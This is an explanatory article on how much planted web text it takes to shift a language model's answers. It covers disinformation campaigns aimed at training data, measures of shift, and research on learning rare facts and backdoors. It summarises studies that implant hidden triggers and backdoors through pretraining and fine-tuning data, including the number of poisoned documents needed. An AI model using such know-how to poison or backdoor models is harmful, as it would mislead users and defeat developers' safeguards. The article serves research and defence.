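# How much planted text it takes to change what a language model says

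## How web text becomes a model's answer, and what counts as a shift

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Developers set a model's internal numbers, called parameters, by training it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Someone who wants a model to repeat a false or one-sided claim can therefore publish the claim online many times and try to get it into the training data. Research papers call this planted text poison. Published estimates of how much is needed range from a few hundred documents to half of the training text on a subject. Much of that variation arises because the experiments count different things and measure different effects.

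The question became public in February 2025, when the American Sunlight Project published *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The report described the Pravda network, a set of automated websites that repost pro-Kremlin material, and estimated that the network publishes more than three million articles a year. The sites had no search function and hardly any readers (the one aimed at the United States drew 955 visits in December 2024), so the Project inferred that their most likely audience was software, including the programs that collect text for large language models (LLMs). It named the technique LLM grooming.

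### From page to answer

A published page goes through several stages before it can affect a chatbot's answer, and text can be lost at each one. First, a crawler, a program that follows links and saves pages, has to fetch it. Many developers build the collections of text their models train on from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each monthly release holds roughly two billion items, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). Common Crawl's crawler saves a page's raw code without running scripts, so it misses articles that a site loads by script. Next, an extraction program removes menus and other boilerplate and keeps the main text.

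Developers then filter the pages. Simple rules remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or on a list of blocked addresses. A classifier removes pages in the wrong language, and a quality filter scores the rest and drops those that look unfit for training. Deduplication removes identical or nearly identical documents, which would matter a great deal for a network that copies the same articles from site to site. The American Sunlight Project wrote that outsiders do not know whether developers remove duplicates, but that was probably too cautious, since *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) lists deduplication among the standard steps and DFRLab reports that Meta does its own deduplication.

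Graf and colleagues studied comments on other people's websites. They express the inclusion probability, the chance that a planted text ends up in the final corpus, as the product of three factors: the chance that the text gets onto a page, the chance that the crawler and extractor then capture it, and the chance that the filters leave it in. Because the factors multiply, one very small factor is enough to keep nearly all the planted text out of the corpus. If the product is p, a campaign that wants n documents in the corpus has to attempt about n/p of them. The amount a campaign publishes therefore differs from the amount a model trains on, and training experiments nearly always control only the second, because they put planted text straight into the corpus.

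The text that survives goes into pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which produces a base model. A base model can continue text but is poor at conversation. Post-training on example conversations and ratings turns it into an assistant. Planted web text enters during pretraining, so any effect has to last through post-training to reach users. Some developers also train a finished model further on newer text, which is called continued pretraining, so later web pages can enter at that point too.

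A chatbot can also repeat a claim it did not learn in training. In retrieval, it searches the live web or a database while it writes an answer, and the pages it finds become part of the text it continues, while its parameters stay the same. One well-ranked page may be enough, and the number of copies in the training corpus doesn't directly affect the result. DFRLab points out that a developer can deal with a bad source in retrieval by blocking its domain, but says that harmful text in the training data requires a full and expensive retraining. The claim about retraining goes further than the experiments support. Graf and colleagues found that ordinary post-training, done without knowing what had been planted, removed most of a planted preference in their larger models.

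Training and retrieval can look the same from outside. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, in *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, states as fact that the Pravda network's articles are in the training data of major chatbots. It cites a NewsGuard test in which chatbots echoed the network's claims about a third of the time, but retrieval could also have produced that figure. Dates can sometimes rule out training. The training text of Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, ends in December 2023, so the model cannot have learned anything from articles published later, which make up most of the network's output.

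### Predicting the next token

Before pretraining, software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next at each position in the corpus, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable.

Early in training, a model might give "Paris" a probability of 5% and "Marseille" 2% as the next word after "The capital of France is". Training once on the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" raises the probability of "Paris" at the expense of the alternatives. A second copy later in the corpus raises it further, while a page that gives Marseille as the capital lowers it. The強 effect of each copy depends on the probability the model already gives the word. Training reduces −log p, where p is the probability of the actual next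 token, and the slope of −log p with respect to that token's raw score is p − 1. The slope is therefore close to its maximum size when p is 5% and close to zero when p is 99%.

Suppose the same opening words occur n times in the corpus and are followed by "Marseille" k times. If this opening were all the model had to learn, the prediction with the lowest total error would be a probability of k/n for "Marseille", whether or not that answer was true. Real models behave differently because they use one set of parameters for every sentence, so what they learn from thousands of other phrasings that name Paris as the French capital also affects this prediction. Still, the simple case shows why a planted sentence should have more effect on a question about which little else has been written.

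In its audit, DFRLab gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed it almost word for word. DFRLab thinks the likely reason is that Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. One article is not enough to establish the cause. Reciting a text is also different from asserting it, since a model might complete the article perfectly and still answer a direct question about the laboratories correctly.

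### Three ways to state an amount

Suppose a campaign gets 1,000 documents into a corpus of a billion, and the corpus then has 2,000 documents on the campaign's topic, including the planted ones. The count of planted documents is 1,000. Their share of the whole corpus is one millionth, or 0.0001%. Their topic share, which is their share of the text on the same question, is one half.

These numbers can change separately. If the developer doubles the corpus by adding recipes and software manuals, the share halves while the count and the topic share stay the same. If the developer doubles it with more of everything except the campaign's own output, the other documents on the topic go from 1,000 to 2,000 and the topic share falls from a half to a third. The main question for experiments is which of the three numbers determines the effect, and researchers tend to report the one their experiment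 was designed around.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) held the number of planted documents fixed. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) instead fixed the planted share of the training text, mostly at 0.1%, or a billion tokens in every trillion. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) continued the pretraining of finished models on a corpus of only true and false versions of a small set of facts, with the false versions making up between 10% and 100% of it. Those percentages are in effect shares of the text on a topic. Because they have a different denominator from Zhang and colleagues' 0.1%, a 50% share in *Layer of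 Truth* doesn't mean that its models were five hundred times as hard to shift.

The length of a "document" also varies between studies. Souly and colleagues planted documents that averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments Graf and colleagues used to test the filters averaged under 40 words.

### Four measures of a shift

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) defines a shift as the percentage of test items on which the model picks the reply that fits a given belief after training, minus the percentage before training on the same items. The starting percentage averaged 16.7% with six replies to choose from, so a result of 20% would have been a shift of only about 3 percentage points. With two replies, the starting percentage is near 50%.

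The crudest of the usual measures is whether a hidden trigger works. The trigger is a rare phrase that training has tied to a special response, called a backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted documents in which a trigger phrase came just before random tokens. They had the trained models continue 300 ordinary text openings with and without the phrase, and scored the results by perplexity, which is roughly the inverse of the probability of the average token. Gibberish scores higher than readable prose, and they counted the attack as a success if the phrase raised perplexity by more than 50. Zhang and colleagues planted a similar trigger and classed a reply as gibberish if its perplexity under a second model exceeded 100. A clean model wouldn't be expected to produce gibberish after a meaningless phrase, so even a modest effect is easy to see. Nobody else writes about the trigger, so the planted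 documents have a topic share of nearly 100% however large the corpus grows.

An ordinary claim has competitors, and for this case researchers compare two rival statements directly. Given a prompt x and two completions a and b, they compute

log p(a|x) − log p(b|x)

which is positive when the model gives a the higher probability and negative when it gives b the higher one. Say a model puts "Paris" at 60% and "Marseille" at 3%. The difference, in natural logarithms, is about 3.0. If training on planted text changes the figures to 30% and 20%, the difference falls to 0.4. That is a large shift, although the likeliest answer is still Paris. For completions of several tokens the log-probabilities add up, which puts the longer completion at a disadvantage. Churina and colleagues use the plain sum, but few of their answers run to more than one token. Graf and colleagues get round the problem by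 comparing sentences that are identical except for two swapped names, such as Citroen and Renault, and they report how often the model favours the planted side. For their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, this was 52.5% without planted text and 71.5% with a share of 0.1%, a shift of 19 percentage points.

Users see the text a model generates, not the probabilities behind it. The rate of false answers is the percentage of questions to which a model replies with the false claim. Replies that match neither the correct answer nor the false claim need a separate category. When Churina and colleagues sorted generated answers into correct, poisoned and ambiguous, the ambiguous ones typically made up 25–35%. A log-likelihood comparison cannot show this group because it allows only two options. Auditors of public chatbots mostly use the rate of false answers because they lack access to the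 models' probabilities.

Planted text may also be meant to change a model's tone. There may then be no single false sentence for a checker to find, so someone has to judge how favourable an open-ended answer is. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a study in *Nature*, compared chatbots' answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese and in English. Human raters found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government over 75% of the time, according to Rediff's *AI Chatbots Learn From State-Controlled Media* (2026). If the language had made no difference, the figure would have been about half. The baseline is the answer in another language, not the same model's answer before training, so the gap alone does not establish that training text caused it.

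An amount of planted text that is enough on one of these measures may be far too little on another. Zhang and colleagues planted several kinds of text in models of the same sizes and gave them all the same post-training. The gibberish trigger still worked at a share of 0.001%, but a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests had no measurable effect on safety at 0.1%, a share a hundred times larger. In Graf and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model, the 19-point shift in the base model shrank to 2.6 points after post-training. One would expect the preference between two statements to move before the spoken answer does, as in the Paris example, but that order is not guaranteed, because a model can come to favour b over a and still give a third answer.

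### Threshold and saturation

A dose-response curve plots the size of the shift against the amount of planted text. Near its lower end is the threshold, the amount above which a test detects a change. (The perplexity rise of 50 is a pass mark on the score, not a threshold in this sense.) Souly and colleagues saw no successful backdoor with 100 documents and a reliable one with 250, so their threshold lies somewhere in between. A threshold depends on the test as much as on the model. In the 709-million-parameter model of Graf and colleagues, the shift after post-training was 2.7 points when planted text made up 0.01% of the data and 0.9 points when it made up 0.1%. Ten times the planted text is unlikely to have had a smaller effect, so differences of this size are probably noise, and any threshold based on them would be due to chance. The curve also doesn't have to jump at the threshold. Churina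 and colleagues observed that models often switch abruptly from a true answer to a false one, but if different facts switch at different doses, the average over many facts rises gradually.

Saturation is the point beyond which more planted text adds little or nothing. In the largest base model of Graf and colleagues, shares of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% produced shifts of 11.2, 18.7 and 19.0 points, so the last tenfold increase added only 0.3 points. In their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the shift was still growing, from 3.0 to 9.5 to 18.6 points. The two models must differ partly because the larger one trained on twenty times as much text, so the same share meant twenty times as many planted tokens. Zhang and colleagues also found a plateau, with the gibberish trigger working about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%. Their plateau is less informative where the trigger already fires on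 nearly every prompt, because a percentage cannot rise past 100. The curve of Graf and colleagues flattened at 71.5%, well below that limit.

In this literature, "saturation" can also mean that one side's text has filled a topic or a language. The American Sunlight Project lists "mass saturation" as a separate possible motive for the Pravda network, one that concerns human readers, and Graf and colleagues warn that planted text can more easily saturate the web in languages with little text of their own. This is better described as a high topic share, since either condition can occur without the other. A model's answers may stop changing while planted text is still a small part of the corpus's text on a question. If the filters drop a campaign's pages, it may change no answers even after writing nearly everything on the web about a question.

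## How repeated exposure turns into something a model knows

Pretraining treats a planted claim the same as a true one, so research on how models learn ordinary facts gives a first idea of how much text a campaign needs. Nearly all of that research uses undisputed facts, which are the easy case because no other text supports a different answer.

Here, a model knows a claim if it gives the claim a high probability in wording that never occurred in training. This falls between reciting a text word for word and asserting its claim when someone asks. Experiments differ in which of the three they measure, and recitation is usually the easiest to produce.

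### Gains and losses between exposures

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how a model learns individual facts. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate states, and resumed pretraining with 120 added passages. GPT-4 wrote the passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. A third of the passages appeared once, a third appeared ten times as identical copies, and a third appeared ten times with different wording each time. Repeats were 100 training steps apart, and each step covered about 4 million tokens.

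Each passage had fifteen test sentences with the last few words missing. Five were copied from the passage, five paraphrased it, and five required the model to combine several sentences from it. Chang and colleagues recorded the log-probability of the missing words at each step. It jumped within a few steps of an exposure, then fell until the next one. The increase was largest for the copied sentences, smaller for the paraphrased ones, and smallest for those that required combining sentences. Each exposure produced a larger increase in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion one.

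More pretraining didn't make the model learn faster. A version that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one that had seen 170 billion. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that much smaller models, of up to 57 million parameters, did learn faster as they memorised more sequences. The number of presentations needed to memorise the k-th sequence fell roughly as k^−0.7, so the thousandth needed under 1% as many as the first. The improvement eventually stopped, though later in larger models. Chang and colleagues' models may already have stopped improving by 170 billion tokens, which would reconcile the two results.

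Between exposures, a model forgets quickly at first and then more slowly. In the version of the 7-billion-parameter model that had trained on 500 billion tokens, each tenfold increase in the time since the last exposure erased about a quarter of the original gain from identical copies. Extending this trend to zero gives the interval after which no gain is left, about 10^11 tokens, or 25,000 training steps. (The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithms, but only base 10 makes sense. With natural logarithms, the interval would be shorter than a single step.) Chang and colleagues call such an interval the learnability threshold. If a fact's appearances are further apart than that, its gains never accumulate, however long training lasts.

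Suppose, for example, that an exposure adds 0.5 to the natural log-probability of a planted word that starts at 0.1%. Suppose also that half of the gain is left after 100 steps, a quarter after 1,000 and nothing after 10,000, which is close to the measured rate of decay. Assume that the remaining gains from separate exposures add up.

- If the text returns every 10,000 steps, each gain has vanished before the next exposure, and the probability is back at 0.1% every time.
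- If it returns every 1,000 steps, the remainders add up to 0.86 of a single gain just before each new exposure. The probability settles at about 0.15%.
- If it returns every 100 steps, they add up to 10.5 gains, and the probability settles at about 19%.

Once training has run for 10,000 steps, further exposures at the same rate only replace what the model forgets. The final level in this example therefore depends on the text's share of the corpus and hardly at all on the total number of exposures.

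The same reasoning gives a rough minimum for a large model. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so with an interval of 100 billion tokens, a fact would have to appear roughly 150 times, evenly spaced, before its gains began to accumulate. This estimate is uncertain because Chang and colleagues followed the forgetting for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure. The interval is therefore an extrapolation by a factor of more than ten, and they warn that the real threshold may differ. Their estimated interval was also shorter in the 1-billion-parameter model, at some 40 billion tokens, and it dropped to about 3 billion in the 7-billion-parameter model when they made each training step sixteen times smaller.

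Later experiments broadly support this account. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a control program tested a 1-billion-parameter model's knowledge of invented facts during pretraining and adjusted how much paraphrased text it inserted to keep that knowledge at a set level. It had to insert 100,000 to 800,000 tokens in every 2.1 billion, or about 0.005% to 0.04%.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested more directly whether memorisation depends on a text's share of the corpus or on its number of copies. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on each. They chose at random which texts to insert and how often, so the differences can't come from some texts being easier to learn. The same number of copies produced weaker memorisation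 in the larger corpus. They also trained 1-billion-parameter models that were given the inserted text at different phases of training, and found that these models could forget text that didn't recur.

In theory, the number of times a pattern appears could matter instead of its share of the corpus. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) analyses a learner that acquires a pattern after some minimum number of occurrences, m, so doubling the corpus halves the share that the pattern needs. Measurements on facts and passages suggest that share matters more, and they differ from the theory because the analysis leaves out forgetting. The constant count that Souly and colleagues found for hidden triggers looks closer to the theory.

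### Exact copies and paraphrases

In Chang and colleagues' experiments, identical copies produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases on all three kinds of test sentence. Those gains faded faster, however, and by the end of the run the model was at about the same level with either. After 500 billion tokens of training, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 25% of its gain on copied sentences with each tenfold increase in the time since exposure to identical text, compared with 21% for paraphrases. On sentences that combined several facts, it lost 20% after identical text and 15% after paraphrases.

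Chang and colleagues use this to explain why removing duplicates from a corpus tends to improve models, but their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. In the 1-billion-parameter model at the same stage, facts from paraphrases faded slightly faster than facts from identical copies, and with smaller training steps there was no consistent difference. They have firmer evidence that paraphrasing narrows the gap between reciting a passage and knowing its facts. Models shown identical copies did much better on copied test sentences than on paraphrased ones, but that gap almost closed when the training passages were paraphrased.

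When a text is repeated many times, a model can get better at predicting it while getting worse at recalling the facts in it. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama model went through the same set of documents 100 times in continued pretraining. Its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, while its predictions of the documents' text kept improving for a time and never got worse. A model trained on trillions of tokens would not fit a planted text so closely, because the corpus also contains billions of unrelated pages. But the result shows that a falling prediction error on planted text is poor evidence that the model has learned the claim.

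### What each further step of effect costs

The experiments so far used invented facts, but Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied real ones in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

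The relation is roughly log-linear, which means that accuracy rises in a straight line when the number of documents is on a logarithmic scale:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(n)

Here n is the number of documents and b is about 10 percentage points. Each 10-point gain in accuracy therefore requires about ten times as many documents. Starting from 10 documents, the first 10-point gain takes 90 more, the next takes 900 more, and the one after that takes 9,000 more. Doubling the number of documents adds about 3 points at any stage, whether that means 50 extra documents or 5,000.

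Kandpal and colleagues checked in two ways whether models miss rare facts because few documents mention them or because those facts are harder. People who had the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where models did worst. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many documents but barely changed on those with few, because the first model had mostly failed them too. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, and the second model trained for correspondingly fewer steps, so a little of the drop probably reflects a weaker model overall.

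Their counts also overstate how many documents a fact needs. When they read a sample of 300 documents, only 33% contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. A count of 10,000 documents is therefore closer to 3,300 that state the fact.

Word-for-word recall follows a similar pattern. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-Neo models the beginnings of passages from their training data and counted a passage as memorised if the model produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Among passages that occurred between 2 and 900 times, the memorised fraction rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies. It was close to zero for passages with only a few copies. A model ten times larger memorised 19 percentage points more.

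The slope varies widely between model families, however, so the number of copies that leads one model to recite a passage may not have the same effect on another. GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters completed 53.6% of passages that occurred 100 times. A T5 model of similar size managed 3.5%, on a somewhat different test in which it had to fill in missing words. T5 models were also more likely to memorise passages with 138 to 158 copies than those with 159 to 196, because many passages in the lower range were mostly blank space. The OPT models trained on a deduplicated collection that overlapped with GPT-Neo's, and even the 66-billion-parameter version reproduced less of GPT-Neo's training data than the smallest GPT-Neo, which has 125 million parameters.

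These are results from 2022, and newer work replaces the straight line with an S-shaped curve. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references existed and had the right details. For the 16 models in their main analysis they fitted

quality = σ(α·log₁₀P + β·log₁₀S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Quality stays near the floor when the model and the literature are both small, climbs through a middle stretch, and levels off near 1.

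The middle of the curve is nearly straight, so an experiment that covers only that part will find a log-linear relation. A tenfold larger literature raised quality by about 0.08 there. At quality q the slope is β·q·(1−q), which is greatest at q = 0.5 and has fallen to about a third of that at q = 0.9. So the factor by which the text must grow to produce the same gain in quality is smallest in the middle and rises towards both ends. The rise at the upper end is one form of saturation. The changing slope also makes long extrapolations risky. Kandpal and colleagues extended their straight line for model size and concluded that answering rare questions well would take a model of 10^15 parameters, according to their introduction, or of more than 10^18, according to a later section.

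The S-curve is better evidence of how a model's response changes with exposure than of how much exposure it needs. Model size and topic size together explained 60% of the variation in quality overall, and 74% to 94% within single model families. A larger literature also contains more separate facts, so another paper on a topic may add new facts without repeating a particular one. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the effect of repetition from that of added facts.

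### Facts that stay unlearned after thousands of repetitions

Forgetting can keep a model from learning a rare fact, but it isn't the only obstacle. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) generated short biographies of invented people, with five attributes each, such as birth city and employer, and mixed them into ordinary web text. Each time a biography appeared, a program shuffled its sentences and chose new templates for them. The researchers counted an attribute as memorised if the model completed a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with exactly the right words.

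When a 70-million-parameter model was trained on biographies of 320,000 people, its accuracy stayed near zero as the biographies' share of the training text rose from 10% to 25%. Accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. For a 410-million-parameter model and 1.28 million people, accuracy was still near zero at a 30% share but reached 80% at a 40% share. Training longer hardly helped. At a 20% share, the smaller model's accuracy was still near zero after 512 billion tokens of training, which included each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues found the same kind of jump when they held the share fixed and increased the size of the model.

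Gu and colleagues attribute this to competition between the biographies and the web text for the model's limited capacity, about two bits per parameter by the estimate they cite. Training reduces the average prediction error over the whole corpus, so the best possible model of a given size uses each bit where it removes the most error. They compare this to packing a knapsack with the items that are worth most for their weight.

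Each bit of capacity used to store a biography reduces error in proportion to f, the frequency with which that biography appears. A bit used on web text reduces error a lot in a small model, which still lacks common patterns of language, and less in a large one, which already has them. As long as web text gives the larger reduction per bit, the biographies get no capacity. Once that reduction drops below f, storing biographies reduces error more. All the biographies are equally frequent, so they reach this point together, and accuracy jumps.

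The argument also predicts how the threshold depends on size. Suppose the error on web text falls with model size M as C + A·M^−α. The return on one more unit of capacity is then the slope of that curve, α·A·M^−(α+1), and setting it equal to f gives

f(threshold) ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

Gu and colleagues measured α at about 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. In a separate experiment with biographies that appeared at different frequencies, they observed an exponent of 1.152, which means that a model ten times larger learns facts about 14 times rarer.

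Another of their results is hard to explain without competition for capacity. The 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from the full set of 1.28 million biographies. When Gu and colleagues kept a random 56% of the set, so that each remaining person came up more often, accuracy rose to about 40%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was near zero.

Shares of 10% to 40% are far more than any campaign could plant, but they cover hundreds of thousands of people. Spread over 320,000 biographies, 30% of the text is about one token in a million for each person, and the threshold falls quickly as models grow. If the power law held up to 70 billion parameters, a thousand times the size of the smaller model, the threshold would be several thousand times lower. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that would be between 20 and 50 appearances of a 100-token biography, depending on the exponent.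 This calculation is crude because it extends the law well past the sizes tested, but the result is similar to that of *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), which finds that models rarely learn facts they have seen eight times or fewer and reach its various levels of recall between about 10 and 100 exposures. The forgetting curve's estimate of 150 isn't far off either. For a fact that nobody contradicts, a reasonable guess is therefore between a few dozen and a few hundred appearances in the corpus. The number also depends on details of training. *What the Loss Curve Misses* finds that training in a four-bit number format, which saves computation, raised the exposures needed per fact from natural text by about half compared with the usual sixteen-bit format.

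Real corpora are less uniform than sets of invented biographies. Gu and colleagues note that facts of different difficulty may have different thresholds, which would make the jump harder to see in a mixed collection. They found indirect support in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 models, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how common a fact is on the web. Within each family, larger models answered questions about less popular subjects, and the relationship between model size and popularity roughly followed a power law. Sharp thresholds also exist for skills. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that OLMo-2 models with 13 and 32 billion parameters learned to compare two named things correctly, the 13-billion model after about a trillion tokens. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters relied on shortcuts, such as the order of the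 names, throughout training.

If the rest of the corpus determines whether a fact is worth storing, as the capacity argument suggests, then a large amount of planted junk text can affect what a model learns even when nobody believes any of it.

### From knowing to asserting

If a model always writes the most likely next word, its answer stays the same until the planted claim becomes more probable than the rival answer, then changes at once. This jump doesn't depend on capacity and would occur even if every exposure added the same small amount. It may explain some of the abrupt flips that Churina and colleagues saw in planted beliefs. Chang and colleagues suggest that well-known facts appear in a model's answers earlier in pretraining than obscure ones because their probabilities reach this point sooner.

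Further training can help a model recall a fact it has only half learned. In *Autolearn* (2026), researchers trained a model on questions and answers drawn from documents. Its success rate rose to as much as 86% on questions it had already answered correctly some of the time. On questions where it had started near zero, the results were erratic, with 54% for one about graphene and 6% for one about banana-shaped galaxies. But this training rehearsed the facts being tested, which ordinary post-training wouldn't normally do for a planted claim. Ordinary post-training may well weaken a model's recall instead. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models' knowledge of small facts weakened from one stage of fine-tuning to the next.

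We can learn little about this from recitation tests, partly because they give the model so much of the original text. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, the 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of the test passages when prompted with 50 tokens of the original, and 65% when prompted with 450. Someone who asks a chatbot a question normally supplies none of the source's wording.

Whether a model learns new information also depends on what it already knows about the subject. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, the strongest predictor of whether a model learned new information about a place or an organisation was how often the name had appeared in its original pretraining. Models learned facts about common names briefly and then lost them, and they learned little or nothing about rare names. The study used continued pretraining that changed only a small set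 of added parameters, so full pretraining may give different results. If the same pattern holds there, a campaign on an obscure subject would face few rival claims but would need more text before the model learned anything about the subject.

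## Whether the number or the share of planted documents matters for hidden triggers

Researchers have used hidden triggers for the most direct tests of whether the effect of planted documents depends on their number or their share of the corpus. It depends mostly on the number, most likely because a hidden trigger has little competing text, even less than an obscure fact. Disputed claims have plenty of competing text, so the finding may not apply to them.

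### The percentage assumption

Before 2025, researchers usually measured how much text an attacker could plant as a percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined how outsiders could alter the public sources that developers collect. As Souly and colleagues summarise it, an attacker could change up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. Zhang and colleagues mostly used a smaller share, 0.1%.

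Even a small percentage of a large model's training data, however, is a lot of text, because developers train larger models on more data. A common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla-optimal training, is about 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, 0.1% of the corpus is 12 million tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 million tokens for one with 13 billion. That is about 7,000 and 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues planted. The size of the corpus therefore protects a large model if an attack's success depends on the share of planted documents, but not if it depends on their number. A larger corpus also draws on more pages where someone could plant text.

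Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so a given share of planted documents was always the same number of documents. Their results therefore couldn't show whether the number or the share matters.

### 250 documents in corpora of different sizes

Souly and colleagues varied the number and the share of planted documents separately. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions, and they ran every combination with three random seeds.

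With 250 planted documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, where an increase of 50 counted as success. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The planted share of the training data was about 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, at only 0.00016%, but the attack was no less effective.

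The model and the corpus grew together across the four sizes, though, so two opposite effects could have cancelled out. More clean text might weaken the planted text, while a larger model might learn more from each document. In extra runs on the two smaller sizes, quadrupling the clean text for the same model made little difference, which suggests that dilution is weak over that range.

There is also good evidence that larger models learn triggers more easily. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, with a planted share of 0.1%. After full post-training, one kind of trigger worked on 13% of prompts in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 93% in the 4-billion-parameter one. A prompt counted if any of 32 attempts succeeded. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter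 model needed 23 planted examples for a reliable backdoor and a 7-billion-parameter one needed 15, although the researchers ran few random seeds.

The number of planted documents needed to create a hidden trigger may not stay constant when a small model trains on a very large corpus. Souly and colleagues tested at most 40 training tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

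The experiment also tested only three doses of planted documents, so "near-constant" is a loose description. The threshold could have moved anywhere between 100 and 250 documents without changing the results. Over a 43-fold range of corpus sizes, that is consistent with a threshold that grows as roughly the fourth root of the corpus. At that rate, 250 documents would become about 670 for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, which is still very few. Souly and colleagues' measurements during training suggest that the real growth is slower. In the runs with 500 planted documents, models of all sizes began to respond to the trigger after seeing about the same number of planted documents.

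### Other responses and other stages of training

Souly and colleagues also tested a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German, to check that the result wasn't limited to gibberish. They used a 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models with published saved states from throughout training, and resumed its training from the halfway point. Models that had seen the same number of planted documents switched language about equally often, even though the planted share ranged from 0.1% to 5%.

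The amount of clean text the model had already seen made no difference either. Souly and colleagues took versions of the model that had completed about a quarter, half and nearly all of their pretraining, and trained each on batches made up entirely of planted text. (A batch is the group of texts a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters.) All three had learned the response after four batches.

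When a batch contained a larger proportion of planted documents, it took more of them in total to implant the trigger. Souly and colleagues suspect this is because learning depends on how many separate adjustments to the model include planted text, and each batch produces only one adjustment, even if it contains fifty planted documents. They don't expect this to matter for text planted on the web, which would be too sparse for many documents to land in the same batch.

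The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of planted examples needed barely changed when the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 90 planted examples were enough for the German trigger to work on more than 80% of prompts, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

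For the GPT-3.5-turbo runs, they fitted the formula

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of planted examples. Solving for β shows that the count for a given success rate grows as log log n, which is extremely slow. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the count for 80% success by only about 17%. Their formula for the Pythia runs doesn't contain n at all. They caution that many other formulas would fit equally well over the range they tested, so the exact form shouldn't carry much weight.

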